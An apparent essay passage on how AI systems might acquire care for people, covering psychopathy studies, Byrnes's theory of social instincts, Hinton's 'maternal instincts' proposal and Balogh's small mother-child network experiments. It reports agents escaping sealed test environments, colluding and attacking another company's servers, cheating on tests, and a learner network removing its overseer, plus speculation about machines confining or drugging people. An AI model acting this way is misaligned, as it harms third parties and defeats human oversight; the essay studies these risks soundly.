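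A robot with a bias towards teaching signals could use them to choose which kind of inference to make. In the block game, the pragmatic robot succeeded every time with people who were signalling, and the literal robot did better with people who were just building. A robot that switched to the pragmatic reading only after eye contact, as infants do according to the theory of natural pedagogy, could succeed 100% of the time with the first group and 80% with the second. This would require people to make eye contact when they meant to teach and not otherwise, so a designer could tell the owner about the rule.

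A built-in rule for interpreting people's reactions could supply one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. If the robot treats a wince or a groan as a sign that something went badly, it can tell the man who loves his phone from the man who uses it compulsively. Observation alone could not justify this rule, since a perverse planner could groan when things go well. But people seem to start with something like it, and a robot that did the same would at least make mistakes about people that they could recognise and correct.

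## From knowing what people want to caring about it

A robot that inferred its owner's wishes perfectly would still need a reason to act on them. In CIRL, the designer supplies the reason by making the owner's reward the robot's own. Nobody sets a child's rewards this way, yet a girl who sees her father trap his finger in a drawer usually cares that he is hurt. Some people seem to understand others' feelings well but care very little about them, and psychologists can study these people to examine understanding and caring separately.

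### People who know and do not mind

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and a readiness to use other people. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser asked 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 offenders without it and 35 healthy people about moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may kill one person to save several. The three groups gave similar answers, and all thought it worse to cause harm with one's own hands than at a distance. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

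James Blair had found something different in 1995. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair's psychopathic offenders tended to treat both as wrong whatever the teacher said, but they may have been trying to make a good impression. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) addressed this by telling 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of any rule, so the prisoners gained nothing by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners identified those acts, although some of the component traits did.

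Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) found a similar split in boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but cared less about hurting them. Autistic boys had more trouble working out people's thoughts but did not show the same lack of concern.

These studies suggest that people who care unusually little about others can still answer moral questions correctly. They don't show that such people could have worked out the answers by themselves. The offenders grew up among people who told them what was wrong, and may know it the way a colour-blind man knows that ripe tomatoes are red. Cima's sample was also small, and a dilemma on paper doesn't test whether someone notices that a friend is upset.

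### Eye contact and callousness

The psychologist Mark Dadds has looked for the origins of this pattern in children with callous-unemotional traits, who show little guilt or empathy. In 2006 he and his colleagues reported that boys with high levels of these traits were poor at recognising fear in faces. When the experimenters told the boys to look at the eyes, the problem temporarily disappeared.

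In a 2012 study by Dadds's team, mothers looked their young children in the eye and showed them love. Among the persistently defiant children, those with high callous-unemotional traits made less eye contact with their mothers and showed less affection. Their mothers were as affectionate as the other mothers, at least during the session.

Dadds suggests that a child who seldom looks at a parent's eyes misses much of what they convey about feelings, and that this disrupts the development of empathy. If he is right, a drive to look at a caregiver helps produce concern as well as supplying information. But the children studied were already several years old, and a weak response to other people's feelings could have made them less interested in eyes. Telling boys to look at eyes improved their recognition of fear, but recognizing fear is different from caring about it. Autistic children also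 often look at eyes less without becoming callous, so reduced eye contact can't be enough on its own to cause callousness.

### The same gap in machines

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador proposes working definitions of knowing and caring that also apply to machines. A system knows that an action is harmful if something inside it represents that fact, and it cares if the fact changes what it does.

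Zador's example is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly in its own sealed environment. They broke out and began communicating, and about 700 joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but it gave way when another agent urged it to continue. A small number of agents quit, and hardly any tried to warn a person. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care.

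His definition of caring also fits a burglar who wears gloves to avoid being caught, because the wrongness of burglary changes what the burglar does. The definition needs a further condition, that the change must favour whoever would be harmed.

*Machine wanting* (2013) gives a reason to expect this gap. It argues that wants and cares are physical things or events, whereas logic deals with propositions, so pure logic cannot produce a want. If so, the agents could have reasoned for longer about what Hugging Face's staff would prefer and still not wanted to spare them, because they also needed a motive that the reasoning could serve.

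### The symbol grounding problem

A designer might try to make an agent care about what people want by rewarding it when its caregiver is happy, but would then have to connect the reward to the right concept inside the agent. Byrnes thinks evolution faced the same problem, because the brain's hardwired steering subsystem can't interpret the concepts that the learning subsystem acquires.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, gives the example of an acquaintance called Rita, who makes a remark about politics implying that she thinks the listener is stupid. The remark should trigger a hardwired reaction. But its meaning exists in the listener's brain only as a pattern of activity among neurons that came to represent Rita, politics and conversation through learning during the listener's lifetime. Genes can't specify a connection to that pattern, because the neurons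 involved depend on what the listener has learned. Learning could form the connection, but only if something marked the right moments as insults.

This is the symbol grounding problem. It also arises for a robot that learns its own concepts. After a year in a household, some pattern in its network might stand for "my owner is disappointed in me", but the pattern would have no label, and the designer would have written the reward function before the pattern formed.

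Byrnes suggests how imprinting might solve an easy version of the problem. For a few hours after a gosling hatches, a crude detector of mother-like objects trains another circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The circuit then stops learning permanently, and a fixed connection carries its output to the hardwired drives. The gosling ends up with a labelled detector for its own mother, though its genes contained no description of her. Rita's opinion is a harder case because it has no characteristic shape or sound.

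### Four ingredients

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of Byrnes's paper, sketches a solution to the harder problem. It combines four ingredients:

1. *Innate detectors.* Circuits in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, much as newborns do. Any of them can switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person".
2. *Learned predictors.* Other circuits learn which thoughts tend to precede a hardwired reaction, and then trigger it themselves. People who fear spiders get nervous when someone tells them there is one behind them. In the same way, the person signal can come on at the thought of an absent friend.
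3. *Involuntary attention.* A spider at the edge of someone's vision interrupts her daydream about a pop star. The predictors therefore link her fear to spiders and not to the pop star. The brainstem can also switch learning off at unsuitable moments.
4. *Brief simulations of another's feeling.* For a fraction of a second, the brain uses its own concepts of feelings to represent how somebody else feels.

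The simulation is the most original part. Normally a woman's sense of how she feels follows signals from her own body. When she notices her boss, Zoe, she briefly stops attending to those signals, and her concepts of feelings shift to fit Zoe instead. If Zoe looks harassed, the concept of stress becomes active. A predictor that learned to recognise stress from the woman's own body now responds to Zoe's stress, and because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem can attribute the stress to Zoe.

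A separate predictor may have learned that meetings with Zoe are stressful for the woman herself. The brain therefore needs at least two predictors for stress, which use different inputs and learn at different times.

Byrnes distinguishes these simulations from ordinary empathy, which can take seconds and often some effort. They are involuntary, and they don't have to lead to kindness, since someone who hates Zoe will run the same simulation and enjoy the result. They also carry only feelings. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains that the steering subsystem can't react to Zoe looking at a saxophone, because it has no concept of a saxophone, but it does have its own signals for things like pain and arousal.

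### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

The steering subsystem then turns the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. A simplified version of Byrnes's rule is

reward = F × A × P

P is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if they seem unhappy. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A is the momentary arousal that the person causes, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. If a close friend is in pain, with P = −0.5, F = 1 and A = 0.8, the reward is −0.4. The same pain in an enemy, with F = −1, gives +0.4.

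*Social drives 1*, which Byrnes published in November 2025, divides these rewards into four streams:

| | They are thinking about me | They are not |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward | Sympathy Reward |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward | Schadenfreude Reward |

One circuit can produce both sympathy and a wish for approval because eye contact triggers it strongly, and someone making eye contact with a person is usually thinking about that person. When the girl looks back from the toy dog and meets her father's eyes, he is pleased mostly with her. After many such moments, she wants him to be pleased with her as well as pleased in general.

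Sympathy Reward supports norms against hurting people. Byrnes thinks a principle such as "prevent suffering" appeals to people largely because the thought of someone suffering is itself unpleasant. This requires a reward that responds to thoughts as well as sights. Otherwise, a child upset by a crying friend would soon learn to relieve her own distress by closing her eyes.

Approval Reward supports whatever norms a person's friends and idols hold. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. People can also get a little of this reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and he guesses that many do so thousands of times a day. If he is right, this habit, like an internalised social reward, would help explain why people follow norms when they are alone.

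The desire for approval might also explain why people punish others for breaking norms, which Kelly found hard to derive from imitation. Someone whose friends admire honesty can gain their approval by being seen to criticise a liar. One reader objected that the first person to punish somebody would have gained no approval for it, since nobody would have known what punishment signalled. Byrnes answered that anger starts in ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters quarrelling over whether to have pizza or sushi. Everyone learns that people get angry about things they dislike, and can then display anger to show what they stand for.

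### The vices of the same drives

A person can avoid the unpleasantness of someone else's suffering by relieving it or by not letting it register. Byrnes lists several ways of doing the latter:

- paying no attention to the person;
- ceasing to see them as a person at all;
- coming to see them as an enemy or as unimportant;
- persuading oneself that they are really fine.

He thinks people dehumanise others partly because doing so feels better. People can also feel sympathy for the wrong things, such as teddy bears, and others can exploit that sympathy by exaggerating their distress.

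The wish for approval leads people to seek status, since admiration is rewarding even when the admirer can do nothing useful in return. The wish also gives them reasons to take credit, hide mistakes and flatter. The things they compete over can be almost arbitrary. If a teenager's friends like baggy jeans, he may feel proud of wearing them and mock a stranger in skinny ones.

### How much of this is conjecture

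Byrnes still calls the 2026 version "a sketch" in its subtitle, and he says his confidence falls as the argument proceeds. He is sure of the general picture and of the detectors and predictors, and fairly comfortable with the parts about attention and simulation. He calls his account of the specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the cells that would represent friends and enemies.

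Evidence from animals is consistent with the theory but could also be explained without it. In one experiment, rats freed only the trapped rats they felt friendly towards, but Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism, such as a reward for hearing a happy squeak, could also lead rats to help.

The theory is also flexible enough to be hard to refute. If one circuit drives both compassion and the wish for approval, we might expect a person with a lot of one to have a lot of the other. Byrnes thinks they often don't go together, and explains this by differences in when the circuit fires. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact, but hardly at all to people in the background, would develop a stronger wish for approval than compassion. That is plausible, but the theory can then fit either result unless somebody measures the reactions separately.

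Psychopathy offers a possible test. Byrnes suggests that it can come from low arousal, which would make A small and so weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval without affecting hunger. He also proposes finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each target.

### The detached lever

A designer who ignored all this and just raised a machine in a kind family would be committing what Yudkowsky calls the detached lever fallacy. The name comes from the plot of an old television series that someone described to him. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain prises off the lever that controls this ability and takes it home, and then his own ship can pass through asteroids too.

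On this view, praise and scolding work by acting on machinery already in the child. People notice praise and scolding because they vary from family to family, and overlook the machinery because it is hidden and always there. Yudkowsky cites creole languages as part of the evidence that this machinery does more than absorb its surroundings. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages without proper grammar go on to speak a language with proper grammar. By contrast, a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would still want to do so however lovingly it was raised.

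He adds that unconditional kindness should be easier to program than kindness that develops only in response to good parents. A designer who can't program unconditional kindness therefore can't rely on the conditional kind either.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay questioned the general rule that conditional responses always need more machinery. A mind that can multiply any two numbers is probably easier to specify than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. If kindness came from a general ability to learn from people, it might need little machinery of its own. Heyes makes a similar case about norms, but her account starts with an innate sensitivity to social rewards, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to a machine without that sensitivity.

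### Building the machinery or borrowing the concepts

In reply, Byrnes proposes working out what the machinery is and building something like it. According to the essay in Asterisk, evolution built a teacher inside the same brain as the learner. An engineer would have to copy this inner teacher before an outside teacher could have much effect.

A copy would not need every part. Byrnes suggests fixing F so that the machine always saw people as friends, which would remove schadenfreude. He worries, though, that the brief simulations depend on the machine having feelings like those it is trying to read. A robot that had never felt anything like pain would have no predictor for it, and might not register its owner's pain. Leaving out spite could also stop it from recognising spite. He thinks a machine might need such emotions at very low levels, or only during training.

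Another reply is that language models may already have the concepts. Yudkowsky wrote his objection in 2008, before any program had absorbed much human writing. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI safety, proposed telling a model to love and protect all humans as a parent loves a child, and then tuning the result. Someone else suggested attaching a steering subsystem to a trained model and pointing it at the model's concepts. This would make the symbol grounding problem much easier, because engineers could look for the concept "my owner is disappointed" in a model that had already learned it.

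The agents at OpenAI show that having the concept is not enough. Zador's essay in The Transmitter describes the last stage of training, which rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, as a veneer that people can easily strip away. He contrasts it with hunger, one of a few wants that have lasting control over a much larger brain. He may be underestimating what training can do. A few of the agents left the attack, and one of the models in Vaid's experiments reported a faulty test every time it saw a teammate's cheating accepted. But reporting a faulty test may reflect a rule against cheating more than concern for anyone. Models seem to have learned from text most of the understanding that Yudkowsky thought they would lack, but developers still have to make the motive last.

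### Which way the care should point

An infant's drives evolved to serve the infant, whereas a parent's drives serve someone weaker who can offer little in return. The parent's drives are closer to what people would want from a powerful machine.

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) find that the mammalian brain has drives in both directions between caregiver and offspring. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems that mammals share. PANIC/GRIEF makes a young animal distressed when it is separated from its caregiver, and CARE makes adults tender towards their offspring. The other five are SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST and PLAY. Sarma and Hay propose that human values consist of these mammalian values plus human cognition and thousands of years of culture. A machine could start with the mammalian part and learn the rest by observing people.

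One example is a household robot that knows a cat is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A robot that assumed people had a CARE system would need fewer examples to learn why it should not cook the cat.

This works well as a set of assumptions about people. A robot can use RAGE to understand an angry customer without having any rage itself. Sarma and Hay also discuss building the machine's own goals around a mammalian core, which is riskier. If a designer has to leave out most of the seven systems and redirect CARE from offspring to humans in general, the mammalian brain offers rather little guidance about what the machine should want.

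Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to care for people as a parent cares for a child. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his speech at a conference in Las Vegas that August. Hinton argued that intelligent agents will soon try to stay alive and gain control, so people should give them "maternal instincts" instead of planning to dominate them. He said the only example of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother being controlled by her baby. He thought most machines with these instincts would not want to remove them, because they would not want people to die.

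According to Entrepreneur, he admitted he did not know how to do this technically. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really", as Balogh records.

The example also supports less control than Hinton suggests. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but can't stop her from taking away the scissors or arranging a vaccination. Mothers also favour their own children, so a designer would have to decide whom the machine should treat as its child.

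### The caring-drive proposal

A proposal on LessWrong describes how researchers might find such an instinct. Its author rejects the idea that one can make an AI friendly by raising it like a child, and wants to recreate the parent's side in simulation:

1. Train agents to survive in a varied world.
2. At some point, place a weaker "baby" agent beside each one, and from then on reward the "mother" only for how long the baby survives.
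3. Test whether the mother protects the baby in unfamiliar situations.
4. Find the mechanism inside her network, work out how to aim it at someone else, and rebuild it from scratch for humans.

Animals evolved the ability to stop caring about a baby when food is short or another baby would have better prospects. The author hopes to avoid this by giving each simulated mother only one baby in her life, so she would never gain by abandoning it.

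Critics doubted that there is a rich mechanism to find. One argued that human instincts for infant care are fairly simple, such as disliking a baby's cries and enjoying its smile, and that parents learn the rest from their culture. In that case, the simulation might produce an agent that quiets the baby without addressing why it is crying.

Another critic noted that people satisfy their caring instincts with cats and dogs, which stay childlike for longer than children and cost less, and that people neuter these pets without their consent. A powerful machine might likewise find something that satisfied its drive better than humans do, or alter humans to make them easier to look after. The author replied that a loving mother will rarely trade her child for a cuter substitute. That is true of mothers today, but they have never been able to design the substitute, as a powerful machine might.

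If only a very advanced agent can develop an interesting form of care, researchers will reach the dangerous capability before they understand the safeguard. The author accepts that the proposal would then be a dead end.

### When the learner becomes stronger than the teacher

A child is weaker than her caregiver for many years, and her drives developed under that condition. A machine might overtake its caregiver quickly, which would change what each drive leads it to do.

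People's attachment to their caregivers loosens as they need less protection. A robot's reward for staying near a person would remain until somebody removed it. A robot strong enough to hold a door shut could satisfy the drive by keeping its owner indoors.

Copying would probably fade as the agent improved, since a learner gains little by imitating someone less capable. DeepMind's sphere agent found better routes than the bot's once it no longer needed to follow the bot. That is good for routes, but an agent that had learned honesty by copying its owner might discard it along with her slow way of loading the dishwasher.

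Approval might lose its force if a machine had nothing to hope for or fear from its owner. In Byrnes's rule, another person's feelings count in proportion to A, which depends on what is at stake in dealing with them. A boss's frown matters partly because she can fire people. Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why powerful people surround themselves with flatterers, and a machine with the same drive could do the same. It might also manufacture approval, as Yudkowsky feared Hibbard's machines would.

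Sympathy also weakens towards people who seem unimportant, though a designer could keep A and F high. The machine would then still care how people felt while gaining far more power to change their feelings directly. Byrnes notes that sympathy alone gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. The desire for approval usually restrains them. A machine that kept its sympathy but no longer needed approval would lack this restraint.

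Parental care is better suited to the change, because it evolved in the stronger party. But human parents hand over control as their children become more capable, and people might never catch up with a machine that kept improving. Christian worries that such machines would spoil people into passivity. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* treats this as a distorted form of care, since good caregiving aims to produce people who can care for others and take a meaningful part in life. A drive only to keep people safe and content would lack that aim, so a designer would need to make the machine care about people's independence too.

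Byrnes has suggested that people might accept not knowing what a machine with good social drives would eventually choose, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next. A critic replied that this was safe for earlier generations only because their successors could not make irreversible mistakes, which a powerful AI could make.

Balogh tested part of the problem with small neural networks. A "mother" network trained a "child" to bring water to thirsty people, then left. The child could earn more by ignoring a request and continuing its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game. Each action had an acceptability score between 0 and 1. Bringing clean water scored 1, missing a deadline 0.2 and giving someone poisoned water 0.

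Multiplying the child's reward by this score would not be enough. If we ignore later rewards, bringing water has a weighted reward of 3 × 1 = 3. If the reward for ignoring the request and continuing the game is 10, its weighted reward is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the child brings the water. If the game's reward is 20, its weighted reward is 4 and the child keeps playing. Balogh therefore used a veto that rules out any action scoring below 0.5 when a higher-scoring one is available, so that no reward for the game can outweigh the request.

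The veto kept working after the mother left and while the child kept learning. In another small world, where the child prepared a remark before making it, the protected networks completed all 270 episodes without a harmful word. But Balogh fixed the definition of harm in advance, and the guarantees hold only if the model of each action's consequences is correct and the child's learning cannot alter the veto.

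When Balogh instead let the child remove its mother during its upbringing, the child did so if the reward for care was small enough relative to its own reward. The experiments did not test a child that had become more capable than its mother. Hinton's hope depends on whether a child would keep the veto if it could get rid of it, and Balogh has no general result on this.
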